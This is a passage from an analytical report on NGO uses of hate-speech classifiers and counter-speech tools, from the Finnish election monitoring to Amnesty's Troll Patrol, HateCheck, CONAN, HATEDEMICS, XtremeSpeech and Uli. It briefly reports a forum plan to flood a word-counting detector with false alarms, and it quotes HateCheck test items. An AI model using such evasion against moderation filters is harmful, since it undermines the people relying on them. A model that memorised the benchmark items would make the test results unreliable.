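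The ombudsman sent two letters to political parties about their candidates and reported one post, which somebody had found by hand, to the police. The ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, said that no more than 20 messages had led to measures, while the researchers' figure was five.

Pimiä also said that her office could not have monitored so many posts without the software and the researchers. But a member of her staff told an interviewer that nobody could rely on the scores, so the staff had to read many more of the campaign's nearly 900 posts a day than they had hoped.

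### Reducing hate to a number

The team had planned to record the type of attack in each message and which of 14 groups it targeted, but gave up because rating severity alone took so long. Merging the four severity levels into two gave a call for violence the same label as a sneer at country people, and an angry rant the same label as a neutral question. The bag-of-words method also discarded word order. This matters for remarks like that of one Finnish politician, who called an immigrant a blemish on the street. The remark contains no slur, and its meaning depends entirely on how the words combine. The system also treated pictures as blank space.

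The data also lacked the context of each post. The researchers considered downloading the surrounding discussions, but that would have meant collecting ordinary citizens' comments for a project that included a state body. They left the lawyers to judge context, though the lawyers' spreadsheet held only the text and the scores, without names or links.

Laaksonen, one of the researchers, calls the classifier adequate in the 2023 chapter *The datafication of hate speech*, but argues that automation required heavily simplifying hate speech, which has many tones and forms. Some of this simplification was avoidable, since people could have labelled targets and types of attack with more hours, and newer language models take word order into account. The missing discussions are harder to recover because they were left out for privacy reasons.

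The simplification was also hard for outsiders to see. Participants without a technical background had expected the software to be more neutral than a person, and one NGO representative had imagined a dashboard showing the level of anger in the campaign. They became more critical after working with the spreadsheets and seeing the mistakes.

### The backlash

Aalto University publicised the project in October 2017. Critics compared it to the Stasi and the "thought police", and members of the team received death threats. Users of a forum popular with opponents of immigration posted the names of one NGO's board members with links to their professional profiles. They also discussed how to defeat the software, for example by adding random words such as "asylum" and "terrorist" to every post to overwhelm officials with false alarms. Many wrongly assumed that the program used a fixed word list,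 but the trick might well have worked against a classifier that counts words.

Ville Tavio, a Finns Party member of parliament, objected in a written question to the government, *Kirjallinen kysymys yhdenvertaisuusvaltuutetun harjoittamasta vaaliehdokkaiden kirjoitusten tarkkailusta* (Tavio, 2017). He argued that the law allowed the ombudsman to commission studies and to give advice and opinions, but not to screen candidates' posts or report one to the police. He added that the law on harassment concerns a hostile or degrading atmosphere, which no algorithm can measure from single messages. He also argued that voters should judge what candidates write, and that fear of a police report might keep future candidates from speaking openly.

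The justice minister, Antti Häkkänen, replied three weeks later. In his reply, published by the Finnish parliament (Eduskunta) as *Vastaus kirjalliseen kysymykseen yhdenvertaisuusvaltuutetun harjoittamasta vaaliehdokkaiden kirjoitusten tarkkailusta* (2017), he said that the ombudsman was independent and that his ministry could not direct or supervise the office. He pointed out that its duties include preventing discrimination in general and that hate speech can amount to illegal harassment. He did not say whether this particular project fell within its powers.

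In its defence, the team said that candidates are public figures, that it read only public posts, and that it had told all the parties beforehand. The parties in parliament had also signed a charter against racism, so the project was checking whether they kept that promise. These points are a better answer to the complaint about privacy than to the one about fear. The ombudsman's office did want to influence what candidates wrote, though one month of monitoring could not show whether it had.

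The ombudsman's role was the most useful part of the project and the hardest to defend. The NGOs had nobody else qualified to decide which posts might be illegal, but the involvement of the office's lawyers let critics describe a volunteer experiment as state surveillance. It made little difference that the one police report did not come from the algorithm.

Futurice had always described the system as a temporary experiment. It published the code, but the team kept the training messages private, partly to avoid spreading them. The Finnish government later bought monitoring from Utopia Analytics, whose *Finland's government will use Utopia to examine online hate speech* describes the aim as forming an overall picture of hate speech, without judging individual messages.

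### Troll Patrol

Amnesty's project, Troll Patrol, also avoided judging individuals. Amnesty had repeatedly asked Twitter for detailed figures on the abuse of women. When Twitter did not provide them, Amnesty set out to produce its own with Element AI, an artificial intelligence company.

The study covered 778 women: 324 politicians from the British parliament and the US Congress, and 454 journalists from news organisations as different as Breitbart and the Guardian. Volunteers saw one tweet at a time with the names removed. They marked it as abusive, problematic or neither, and then said what kind of abuse it contained, such as sexism, racism or a physical threat. They had a video tutorial, written definitions with examples, and a forum for discussing difficult cases with each other and Amnesty's researchers.

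Amnesty International's findings document, *Troll Patrol*, defines an abusive tweet as one that breaks Twitter's rules, for example by threatening someone because of her race or gender, or by using repeated slurs. A problematic tweet is hurtful or hostile, especially if the recipient gets many like it, but does not necessarily break the rules. Both categories are wider than hate speech, since a tweet can be hostile to one politician without attacking women as a group. Umati's monitors would have discarded many of the tweets in both categories.

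More than 6,500 people from over 150 countries took part in labelling the tweets. The findings document says they labelled 288,000, while Amnesty International UK's press release, *Women abused on Twitter every 30 seconds* (2018), says 228,000. The technical paper, *A large-scale crowd-sourced analysis of abuse against women journalists and politicians* (Delisle, Kalaitzis and colleagues, 2019), describes a pool of 275,000 tweets, so the lower figure fits better unless Amnesty later enlarged the pool.

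### From labelled tweets to 1.1 million

In 2017, 14.5 million tweets mentioned these women. Element AI obtained 2.2 million of them and sampled 215,000 for labelling, in proportion to each day's traffic. The team added 60,000 tweets that an older classifier had marked as probably abusive, to keep the volunteers interested and the estimates stable.

This made the pool more abusive than Twitter, so each tweet needed a weight equal to its type's share of all the tweets divided by that type's share of the pool. For example, if the older classifier marks 10% of all tweets but 30% of the pool, a marked tweet counts as 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33 of a tweet, and an unmarked one as 0.90 / 0.70 = 1.29. If volunteers find abuse in 30% of the marked tweets and 4% of the others, the unweighted share of abusive tweets is 11.8% and the weighted share is 6.6%. The real calculation was done separately for each day.

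The published estimate was 7.1%, which Amnesty announced as 1.1 million abusive or problematic tweets, or one every 30 seconds. The 1.1 million is a count of mentions, 225,766 of journalists and 867,136 of politicians, so a tweet naming two of the women counts twice. The team could collect only tweets that were still online in March 2018, so the figure leaves out any abuse already deleted by Twitter or the people who posted it.

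Most of the 1.1 million mentions were in the milder category, "problematic". Among mentions of politicians, 5.85% were problematic and 1.27% abusive, and the figures for journalists were almost the same. At these rates, fewer than 200,000 of the 1.1 million were abusive.

The best-known comparison between groups also mixes the abusive and problematic categories. According to the press release, Black women were 84% more likely than white women to be mentioned in abusive or problematic tweets. In the findings document's table, 2.2% of mentions of Black women were abusive, against 1.2% for white women, which gives about 84%. With problematic tweets included, the shares are 11.1% and 6.8%, a smaller but still large difference of about 63%.

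### Volunteers, experts and the model

Amnesty's researcher on online abuse, the project's manager and an outside specialist checked the volunteers' work. The findings document reports that they labelled 1,000 tweets, while Delisle and colleagues report 568. Two of the three worked for Amnesty, so the expert labels largely reflect Amnesty's reading of its definitions.

The experts agreed with each other more than the volunteers did on whether a tweet contained abuse, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 against 0.26. Kappa counts a disagreement between "problematic" and "abusive" the same as one between "no abuse" and "abusive". A second measure that allows for the order of the categories gave 0.70 and 0.35. The gap was wider for the type of abuse, with kappas of 0.74 and 0.16. The volunteers were mostly Amnesty members and supporters, and the project did not select them for having experienced such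 abuse.

Element AI then fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, on the volunteers' labels. The model still used word lists, because the team added a component trained on 1,300 possibly abusive words from a public list and 1,000 words that were especially common in the abusive tweets. The table compares this model and several alternatives with the experts' majority labels, treating "problematic" and "abusive" as one category.

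| Source of labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Volunteers' majority vote | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Davidson and colleagues' classifier | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Amnesty's older classifier | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| A commercial tool's sentiment labels | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The model did about as well as the volunteers whose labels it was trained on. There were too few expert-labelled tweets for the difference between 0.47 and 0.46 to be meaningful. The paper also reports each classifier at its best F1, which slightly overstates performance.

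Amnesty instead told the public that the model had about 50% accuracy compared with the experts, since it flagged 2 tweets in 14 and they flagged 1. These rates mean that the model's precision, the share of its flags that were right, was at most 50%, and lower if it missed any tweets the experts flagged.

The technical paper reports figures for a more cautious setting. Among the same 1,400 tweets, a recall of 0.44 means that the model finds 44 of the 100 that the experts flagged and misses 56. A precision of 0.50 means that it flags 88 in all, 44 of them wrongly. About half of its flags are right, as Amnesty wrote, but the public explanation left out the missed tweets.

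It is also wrong to call the 50% accuracy. At the cautious setting, the model makes 44 false alarms and 56 misses in 1,400 tweets, an accuracy of 93%. A program that flagged nothing would be just as accurate. The model's flags can still help a moderator who would otherwise read tweets at random, because half of the flagged tweets are worth reading, compared with one in 14 of all tweets.

The figure of 1.1 million could not have been a simple count of the model's flags, because a model that flagged 2 tweets in 14 would have produced about twice as many. The published share of 7.1% matches the experts' rate of 1 in 14.

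### Twitter's objection

Twitter asked Amnesty to clarify the term "problematic", citing the need to protect free expression and to draft policies clearly and narrowly. This would be a serious objection to a rule for deleting tweets, but Amnesty acknowledged that problematic tweets may be legitimate speech that Twitter would not have to remove. It included them because many hostile messages together can drive a woman off the platform even if each one is permissible.

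Milena Marin, who led the project for Amnesty, said it "isn't about policing Twitter or forcing it to remove content". Amnesty wanted Twitter to publish how many reports of abuse it received in each category, how quickly it responded, how many moderators it had for each language, and how its algorithms worked. Amnesty argued that automated systems could help trained moderators but should not replace them.

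A vague category does less harm in a survey than in a rule, because a survey doesn't get anyone's post removed. Still, Amnesty made the objection easier to raise by announcing the two categories as one number. The model's training also merged them, so moderators could not use it to separate flagged tweets that broke Twitter's rules from those that were merely unpleasant.

Five days before Amnesty published its findings, Twitter released figures on how it enforced its rules, which was one of Amnesty's main recommendations. Users had reported 2.8 million accounts for abuse, and the company had acted against 248,000, about 9%. Amnesty welcomed the release but objected that Twitter had counted accounts instead of tweets and given no response times. Vijaya Gadde, who led Twitter's legal and safety work, responded to the study with a general promise of public accountability. Business & Human Rights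 Resource Centre's *Amnesty Intl. finds high levels of online abuse of women on Twitter* reproduces her response.

Amnesty later studied online abuse during Argentina's abortion debates and abuse of women politicians during India's 2019 election, according to its report on Twitter's progress (Amnesty International, 2020). In November 2022, Amnesty International USA (2022) responded to reports that Elon Musk, Twitter's new owner, had laid off the company's human rights team and the team responsible for algorithmic transparency.

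## NGO staff as test designers and users, 2018 to 2026

Amnesty's volunteers labelled tweets. From 2018, staff and volunteers of other NGOs helped researchers decide what to test detectors on. They also wrote replies to hateful posts, later with software that suggested the wording.

### HateCheck: from interviews to 29 tests

A test set collected in the same way as the training posts tends to have the same gaps, so a good score can hide a serious weakness. Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck in 2021 to expose such weaknesses. They interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American NGOs that deal with online hate, reviewed earlier research, and used both to list things a detector should be able to do, such as catching a slur with a digit in place of a letter or not flagging a neutral mention of a minority. They kept the 29 abilities that they could test with short English sentences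 whose correct label was clear. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful posts, and eleven contain harmless posts that resemble hate.

HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. It therefore doesn't count insulting one person for some other reason as hate speech, and neither did Umati's monitors. The researchers made most of the 3,728 test posts from templates with a gap for the name of a group, which they filled with women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. This lets anyone check whether a detector protects all seven groups equally.

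One test for negated hate pairs the hateful sentence "Orvans deserve to die" with the near-copy "No Orvan deserves to die". A model that flags both is probably reacting to a group's name near the word "die", while one that flags neither has missed a call for killing. A model handles the negation correctly only if it flags just the first sentence.

Another test contains 173 posts that quote hate to condemn it, such as "Anyone who writes 'Orvans are vermin' should be ashamed". This post contains a complete hateful sentence, and only the surrounding words make the post harmless. NGOs have a direct interest in this test because their own replies and reports often quote what they object to.

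Röttger and colleagues tried the tests on two fine-tuned BERT models and two commercial products. Both BERT models wrongly flagged most of the negated and quoted posts. So did Google's Perspective, which was the most accurate of the four overall. It flagged nearly all the negated posts and more than four in five of the quoted ones. The other product, SiftNinja, passed most of these tests, but only because it flagged very little, including most of the real hate. (Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.)

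### How newer models do

In 2025, Melis and colleagues ran HateCheck on the three small open models from their experiment with definitions. The table shows how often each model got these harmless posts wrong, averaged over the definitions in the prompts.

| Harmless post | Llama-3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes hate to condemn it | 94% | 77% | 85% |
| Refers to hate to condemn it | 80% | 42% | 69% |
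| Negates a hateful statement | 37% | under 24% | 22% |

The models handled negation much better than the 2021 models but handled quotation no better. Commercial services had similar trouble. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five of them with more than five million queries, found that they flagged too much counter-speech and missed too much implicit hate.

The larger models of 2026 have mostly closed the gap. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models in September 2026. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hateful and harmless posts that a model classifies correctly, was between 0.953 and 0.966. One model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, still flagged 27 of the 173 quoting posts, or 16%. Its explanations noted the quotation but still objected to the quoted words. Wang and Song do not report results for negated hate separately. However, only 26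 posts were misclassified by all four models, and 24 of those abused individuals or targets outside the definition, so at most two could have been negated posts.

On the gap-filling templates, Hy4 Preview missed hateful posts about women 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical posts about the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. For example, Hy4 Preview labelled "I really can't stand trans people like you" hateful, but described the same sentence about women as personal dislike of an individual. The 2021 BERT models had also done worse on posts about women.

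Wang and Song then added HateCheck's own definition to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women narrowed slightly, possibly by chance. But the definition does not list immigration status, and Hy4 missed 13 more posts about immigrants than before, on the ground that the definition left them out. An NGO that writes a list of protected groups into a prompt should therefore check how well the model detects hate against every group, including those not on the list.

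Passing HateCheck is weaker evidence about a model than failing it. The posts are short and artificial, and they have been public for years, so newer models may have seen them in training. Real usage is harder to classify. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested four general-purpose models and four built for moderation on reclaimed slurs labelled by community members. None reliably agreed with those labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black speakers. HateCheck also covers only English, though *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten more languages.

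### CONAN: replies written by NGO operators

Some NGOs train "operators", often volunteers, to answer hateful posts. Researchers at Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research institute in Trento, Italy, built CONAN, a collection of good replies, to develop software that could help these operators. Chung's *Counter Narrative Generation for Fighting Online Hate Speech* (2022) describes CONAN as the first large dataset of expert replies to hate in English, French and Italian.

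NGO trainers first wrote typical anti-Muslim messages so the collection would cover the usual arguments. About 100 operators then replied to them, producing some 4,000 pairs of a hateful message and a reply. The researchers expanded these to about 14,000 pairs by paraphrasing the hateful messages and translating pairs between languages, so many replies in the larger set are repeated.

*Generating Counter Narratives against Online Hate Speech* (Tekiroğlu, Chung and Guerini, 2020) compared 100 of these pairs with 100 from each of two cheaper sources, social media and paid online workers. Half of the social media replies were themselves hostile. The paid workers' replies were polite, but 76 of the 100 only denounced the message, for example by asking the author not to use a word again. Only 10 of the operators' replies did that. Most of the rest offered facts or arguments, such as pointing out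 that most sexual assaults are committed by someone the victim knows.

Because operators' time was limited, Tekiroğlu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, on the pairs and had it produce new ones. Non-experts filtered the new pairs before operators corrected them.

### A platform that finds posts and suggests answers

*Empowering NGOs in countering online hate messages* (Chung, Tekiroğlu and colleagues, 2021) describes a website for the daily work of operators at Stop Hate UK, the Collectif contre l'islamophobie en France and the Italian section of Amnesty. It offered monitoring, as did other tools such as the dashboard of Cardiff University's HateLab, and also helped operators write replies.

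The monitoring part also relied on a lexicon. Social scientists and operators chose about 20 keywords and hashtags per language, such as #banislam, and the platform searched Twitter for them. Between October 2018 and May 2019 it collected 3.1 million matching tweets, 78% of them retweets. No classifier checked whether a match was hateful, so tweets attacking #banislam were counted too. Operators could see which hashtags appeared together and which users spread them, and the platform marked days when a term was unusually frequent.

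The reply tool searched CONAN for the pairs most similar to the post and displayed their four replies, along with an empty box for a new one. It compared the words in the messages to measure similarity and gave rare ones more weight, as the Finnish classifier had. "Muslims" appears in most messages and counts for little, while "integrate" counts for a lot, so a post claiming that Muslims refuse to integrate would bring up replies about integration. A post making the same claim in other words might not. The researchers preferred this method to generating text because the generators of the time often produced dull or ungrammatical answers. The method tended to repeat replies, which can damage an operator's credibility, so they asked operators to rephrase the suggestions.

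### The trial with 112 operators

The trial involved 19 operators in Britain, 42 in France and 51 in Italy. The researchers randomly assigned 62 of them to the platform with the reply tool and 50 to the platform without it. Each NGO held one day for each version, on which operators worked through set tasks and then filled in questionnaires.

Operators liked both versions. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the platform's novelty at 1.75 with the reply tool and 1.27 without it. The version with the tool also scored higher on every other measure, but by at most 0.23 points. Operators rated their satisfaction with the suggestions at 6.85 out of 10 on average, the lowest of their six ratings. The paper reports 55 questionnaires from the group without the tool, although only 50 people were assigned to that group.

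The headline result was that the tool halved the time needed for a reply. The figures below are average minutes per reply.

| Country | Estimate without the tool | Adapting a suggestion | Writing a new reply after seeing suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 8 | 4.95 | 4.21 |
| France | 8 | 2.13 | 3.62 |
| Italy | 8 | 4.30 | 4.98 |

The researchers estimated the 8 minutes in a separate session in each country, not in the randomised comparison, where the group without the tool did not have to write replies. Operators who rejected all four suggestions and wrote their own reply also took only about 4 to 5 minutes. The suggestions may have given them ideas, or they may have worked faster on a test day than in the session that produced the estimate. The tool probably saved time, especially in France, but the trial did not measure how much. British operators were slower when they adapted a suggestion,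 which the researchers attribute to their better training.

Still, operators used the suggestions a great deal, saving 999 adapted replies compared with 335 new ones. Some called the tool a possible game changer for beginners, and some said that nobody should post its suggestions word for word. They complained that the platform covered only Twitter and missed any post without one of the chosen terms. Some wanted to profile and follow individual haters, but the researchers refused to offer this on ethical grounds and because of EU data protection law.

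The trial measured the operators' experience and speed but did not follow what happened after a reply appeared online. It therefore cannot show whether people posting hate stopped, whether readers changed their minds or whether Muslims who saw the exchange felt supported. It covered only anti-Muslim hate, which has recognisable hashtags. The researchers expected misogyny to be harder because it is often subtler.

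### HATEDEMICS and ECLIPSE

FBK continued this work in HATEDEMICS, an EU-funded project that ran from April 2024 to March 2026 and involved fact-checkers as well as NGOs. Its premise was that false claims and hatred often appear in the same message, but the people who respond to them work separately.

HATEDEMICS's *AI Against Hate and Misinformation* (2025), a conference report, describes a platform in Italian, Spanish, English, Polish and Maltese. One part lets users explore more than 10 million Telegram messages from 2022, with labels for hateful content, claims worth checking and the minority targeted. The other is a chatbot that students use to practise replying. The presentation of the platform gives no error rates, so it is unclear how reliable the labels are.

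The 49 people who tried the project's interface for collecting dialogues found its translations inaccurate, especially in Maltese, and its replies unnatural and overloaded with numbers. In separate sessions with 68 people, participants asked for ways to filter out trolls and for alternatives to direct confrontation. They did not agree on a definition of hate speech.

For the project's *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026) wrote 108 hateful messages based on claims that fact-checkers had examined. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini replied to each message in three styles. One followed fact-checkers' rules (precise, unemotional, sourced), one followed NGO guidelines (polite, empathetic, challenging the stereotype), and a new third style combined the two. For each reply, the model received a relevant fact-checking article,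 NGO material or both. Twelve NGO operators and eleven fact-checkers then corrected the 324 replies.

They left 40% of the replies unchanged. NGO operators changed 73% of the replies in their own style, and fact-checkers changed 45% of theirs. Many edits removed stock phrases such as "it's important to recognize". Six volunteers compared the most heavily edited replies with the originals and preferred the edited version in about two thirds of cases, although they often disagreed with each other.

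Editing a reply took 8 minutes on average, the same as the 2021 estimate for writing one from scratch. The tasks differ, since the experts also had to check facts and mark the passages that supported them. But the study had no group writing from scratch, so it cannot show that the model saved time. Preparing the guidelines, documents and messages took another five person-months.

In the second part, 37 people recruited online rated the edited replies from a bystander's point of view. Higher scores are better.

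| Style of reply | Corrects the facts | Challenges the stereotype | Discourages agreement | Promotes empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker | 3.37 | 2.57 | 2.88 | 1.96 |
| NGO | 2.43 | 2.94 | 2.71 | 2.96 |
| Combined | 3.46 | 3.22 | 3.13 | 2.91 |

The combined style did well on everything, which supports the project's premise. The paper goes too far in concluding that combined replies discourage agreement significantly more than fact-checkers' replies, because the reported test compares combined replies with the NGO style, which scored lowest. Raters judged how good a reply looked, and nobody measured whether it changed a bystander's opinion.

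HATEDEMICS held its final conference in Granada on 26 March 2026. Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *HATEDEMICS wraps up, opening new paths against hate and disinformation* (2026) also announces its successor, ECLIPSE, a three-year project that began in autumn 2025 and is meant to tailor replies to situations and individual users. The EU's project page on CORDIS, *Fighting hate and falsehoods*, lists ECLIPSE pilots in Belgium, Germany and Austria, Italy, Britain, Spain and Turkey. Only announcements about ECLIPSE are available so far, but two of its plans deserve attention during the pilots. Tailoring replies to individuals may require the kind of profiling that the researchers refused to offer in 2021, and including police forces could expose NGOs to the accusations of state surveillance that followed the Finnish project.

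### Is it better to reply than to remove?

The main argument for replying to hate speech is that an NGO can do it without permission. Removal depends on a platform or a court, and Twitter deleted only 43.5% of the posts that users reported, according to European Commission figures cited in Chung and colleagues' 2021 paper. A reply restricts nobody's speech, so it avoids accusations of censorship and the damage done when a detector is wrong. It can also reach other readers, who may be easier to persuade than the post's author.

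However, replying to an attack leaves it online, where its targets can still see it, and may draw more attention to it. The work also exposes operators to hate for hours at a time, and many use fake profiles for their own safety. Software can reduce the time they spend writing, but someone still has to read the posts.

The best evidence that replies can change behaviour comes from a field experiment by Hangartner and colleagues, published in 2021. They randomly assigned 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages to receive one of three kinds of reply or none. Replies that appealed to empathy with the targets led users to delete slightly more of their old xenophobic posts (0.2 standard deviations) and write slightly fewer new ones over the next four weeks (0.1 standard deviations). Humour and warnings about consequences had no consistent effect. The result favours the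 NGO and combined styles over the fact-checkers' style, which scored lowest on empathy in the HATEDEMICS ratings.

Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation*, reviewed 100 publications and concluded that researchers still do not know which kinds of reply work best, under what conditions, or against which harms. Some findings suggest limits for NGOs. In one experiment, a reply was more likely to change an author's behaviour if it came from a member of the author's own group with many followers. An operator with a new fake profile usually lacks these advantages. Other studies found that a few people can steer a discussion if its audience holds moderate views, so replying in a forum of committed extremists is probably a waste of effort.

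An NGO could test its replies with little extra work. Operators already find more posts than they can answer, so they could choose at random which ones to answer, then compare the later posts of people who got a reply with those of people who didn't.

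## Targeted communities set the definitions and labels, from 2020

The NGO staff interviewed for HateCheck advised researchers, who then wrote the tests. Two projects from the same period gave people close to the harm more control. In XtremeSpeech, fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya chose the posts, labelled them and helped revise the categories. In Uli, Indian activists and researchers defined gendered abuse and labelled tweets for a tool that hides abuse from its user.

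### Fact-checkers choose the posts

XtremeSpeech came out of AI4Dignity, an LMU Munich project that brought together anthropologists and computational linguists. *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2022) argues that companies and governments should not control the definition of hate speech, and that hired outsiders may never see the posts that a minority has to live with. The anthropologists therefore interviewed and recruited 13 independent fact-checkers, who regularly deal with hateful posts, the people who spread them and the people they target. Four were in Germany, four in India, three in Brazil and two in Kenya.

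When fact-checkers came across an extreme post, they pasted it into a web form and labelled it. The researchers did not search for keywords, so they could include posts without slurs and posts from WhatsApp groups, which a keyword search of public sites does not reach. One Kenyan post reads "such horrible things can only be found in Luo Nyanza". The Luo are an ethnic group and Nyanza is a province, so the post blames the Luo for the horrible things and hints that retaliation might be justified.

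Between late 2020 and the end of 2021, the 13 fact-checkers collected 20,297 passages, about 5,000 per country. The contents depend on where they looked. All the Brazilian passages came from WhatsApp, for example, while the German ones came from five public or semi-public platforms. Differences between the countries are therefore weak evidence of which country has more hate speech.

### Three degrees of extremity

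AI4Dignity held a half-day meeting with fact-checkers and civil society groups to develop the labelling form and discuss the risks of publishing the data. The project uses "extreme speech" to mean speech that pushes the boundaries of civil language, and divides it into three categories.

| Category | What it covers | Proposed response | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | Uncivil speech about a protected group or an institution of power | Moderate, usually without removing | 13,031 |
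| Exclusionary | Speech that calls for or implies excluding a vulnerable group | Usually remove | 4,901 |
| Dangerous | Speech with a reasonable chance of triggering harm, such as ostracism or deportation | Usually remove | 2,365 |

A passage counts as dangerous only if it calls for harm, its author has a lot of influence, the audience has fears the author can cultivate, the target is historically disadvantaged, and the medium is influential. Requiring all five makes this definition stricter than Susan Benesch's guide and much stricter than Umati's table, which put every call to kill in the top category.

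Attacks on politicians, established media and the state could only be labelled derogatory, however harsh they were, because the team did not want a detector to filter out political debate. "Throw all Orvans out of the country" would be exclusionary, but "Throw all ministers out of the country" would be derogatory. The exception is an attack on an institution that implies excluding a vulnerable group, such as a post calling the courts a nest of Orvans. Udupa (2023) explains in *Extreme speech* that derogatory speech is hard to judge because people use rude language to speak back to power, but a comic insult can quickly turn into abuse and threats.

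More than 5,600 labels mark attacks on institutions of power, three quarters of them on politicians. The paper also counts civil society advocates as institutions of power and labels 134 attacks on them. An NGO adopting the scheme should probably change this rule, because activists rarely have the protection ministers have, and the rule keeps even threats against activists out of the categories meant for removal.

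### What the Kenyan fact-checkers changed

The two Kenyan fact-checkers disagreed about how to label the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin, who make up about 17% and 13% of the population and were both in power at the time. One labelled them ethnic minorities because political conflicts often set them against everybody else. The other labelled them indigenous groups. After several discussions, they agreed on a new label, "large ethnic group", and relabelled every passage that either of the old labels might have affected. The new label became the most common for Kenyan targets, with 2,273 passages.

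Large ethnic groups stayed on the list of protected groups, so a call to drive out the Kikuyu can still be marked for removal. But one condition for dangerous speech is that its target is historically disadvantaged, and a group in power may not be. Applying this condition strictly would exclude much of the speech that worried Umati's monitors. The fact-checkers seem to have applied it loosely, since "Kikuyus" is one of the most frequent words in the Kenyan passages labelled dangerous.

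A similar question came up in India, where one fact-checker asked whether attacks by communists on a right-wing group in Kerala were exclusionary, given that the group was a numerical minority there. Outsiders writing the labelling scheme might have used the word "minority" without noticing that it could mean either a small group or one with little power.

### How often the fact-checkers agreed

In each country, the team had 2,500 passages labelled again by another fact-checker, who saw only the text.

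| Country | Derogatory | Exclusionary | Dangerous | Same label | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 4,774 | 115 | 220 | 86% | 0.08 |
| Germany | 2,643 | 2,340 | 16 | 68% | 0.35 |
| India | 2,225 | 1,422 | 1,361 | 40% | 0.11 |
| Kenya | 3,389 | 1,024 | 768 | 58% | 0.13 |

Brazil had the highest raw agreement and the lowest kappa. Nearly all its passages were derogatory, so two people labelling at random at the same rates would have agreed on about 85% of them. Across all four countries, kappa was 0.23.

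Agreement fell as severity rose, from 78% for derogatory passages to 40% for exclusionary ones and 19% for dangerous ones. This is partly because most of the conditions for dangerous speech concern the speaker, the audience and the medium. The person who found a post in a WhatsApp group might know who wrote it and who was reading it, but a colleague who saw only the text could not.

Maronikolakis and colleagues reasonably defend the low scores by noting that their collection contains no harmless posts, so the fact-checkers had only difficult distinctions to make. The fact-checkers agreed much better on who was being attacked (kappa 0.69). But the decision to remove a post depends on its severity, and they agreed on severity for only 46% of the passages marked for removal.

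### The models trained on their labels

The researchers fine-tuned several language models to separate derogatory passages from those marked for removal. The table shows results for models that were first trained on text in each country's main local language. The last column shows how closely the fact-checkers agreed with one another on removal.

| Country | Derogatory passages classified correctly | Removal passages classified correctly | Fact-checkers' agreement on removal |
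|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 99.7% | 29% | 7% |
| Germany | 72% | 69% | 62% |
| India | 72% | 76% | 40% |
| Kenya | 87% | 51% | 43% |

The paper calls the model scores F1, but they behave like recall. A program that gives every passage the most common label scores 100 on that label and 0 on the others, but its F1 on the common label would be below 100 because some of its guesses are wrong. We therefore can't tell from these scores how many of the model's removal flags were wrong.

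The models matched the original removal labels more often than a second fact-checker did, but this doesn't mean they are better at deciding what should be removed. The same people labelled the training and test passages, so a model could learn their habits and favourite topics. An analysis of one model also found that it relied heavily on keywords and the names of groups, such as "luo", "kikuyu" and "muslims".

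The biggest obstacle to using these models is that their data contains no harmless posts. The researchers left them out to limit the fact-checkers' workload, so the data can't show how a model would treat an ordinary news report about Muslims. They also warn against using the data to pre-train models for real-world tasks, and their models did badly when applied to another country. The working method may transfer better. According to CORDIS, the project advised UN Peace Operations on repeating it in under-served languages.

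### Uli: abuse as its targets see it

Two Indian organisations, Tattle (a group of technologists, researchers and artists) and the Centre for Internet and Society, built Uli, which is named after the Tamil word for chisel. Uli was meant to change only what its own user sees, whereas XtremeSpeech's categories were meant to guide the removal of content for all users.

Uli's developers began in 2021 by interviewing more than thirty South Asian activists and researchers who work on gender and minority rights. *The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss et al., 2023) reports that participants were not worried about the tool hiding too much and were more concerned about abuse that platforms allow. A video editor who helped develop Uli gave DW Akademie the example of men writing "Hey sweety, did you wake up already?" under women's selfies. She saw this as stalking, since the man wants to know when the woman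 wakes up and whether she is at home, but Twitter did not act on her reports.

Four members of the team, all from marginalised genders, spent three months labelling small batches of tweets. They tried detailed categories such as body shaming, sarcasm and threats, then cut them down because the activists who would do most of the labelling had other jobs. They brought in the activists once agreement among the four passed 0.3, whereas the Finnish election team had required 0.7.

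The activists first worked in pairs, labelling 100 posts and discussing their disagreements, and repeated this two or three times. Some disagreements arose because the posts lacked context and each annotator imagined a different one. The team had removed the names of senders and recipients, so a reader had to guess whether an insult was aimed at a woman. It responded by splitting its main question in two, which left three questions per post:

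1. Undirected abuse: is the post gendered abuse when it is not directed at a person of marginalised gender or sexuality?
2. Directed abuse: is the post gendered abuse when it is directed at such a person?
3. Explicit language: is the post explicit or aggressive?

The question about directed abuse is meant to be the broader of the first two. "Go back where you came from" doesn't mention gender, but the activists considered any hate speech aimed at a woman or a trans person to be gendered abuse. Tattle's *Making of Uli* (2022) gives a mocking tweet about a "Feminist and Victim card gang" as an example. The tool was meant to hide posts that got a yes to all three questions.

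The paper's final list of guidelines swaps the explanations of the first two questions, so that the explanation of directed abuse appears under the question about undirected abuse. This may be only a slip in the paper. But one Hindi annotator marked 412 posts as abusive when undirected and not abusive when directed, and one Tamil annotator did the same with 234. Those labels make little sense if directed abuse is the broader category.

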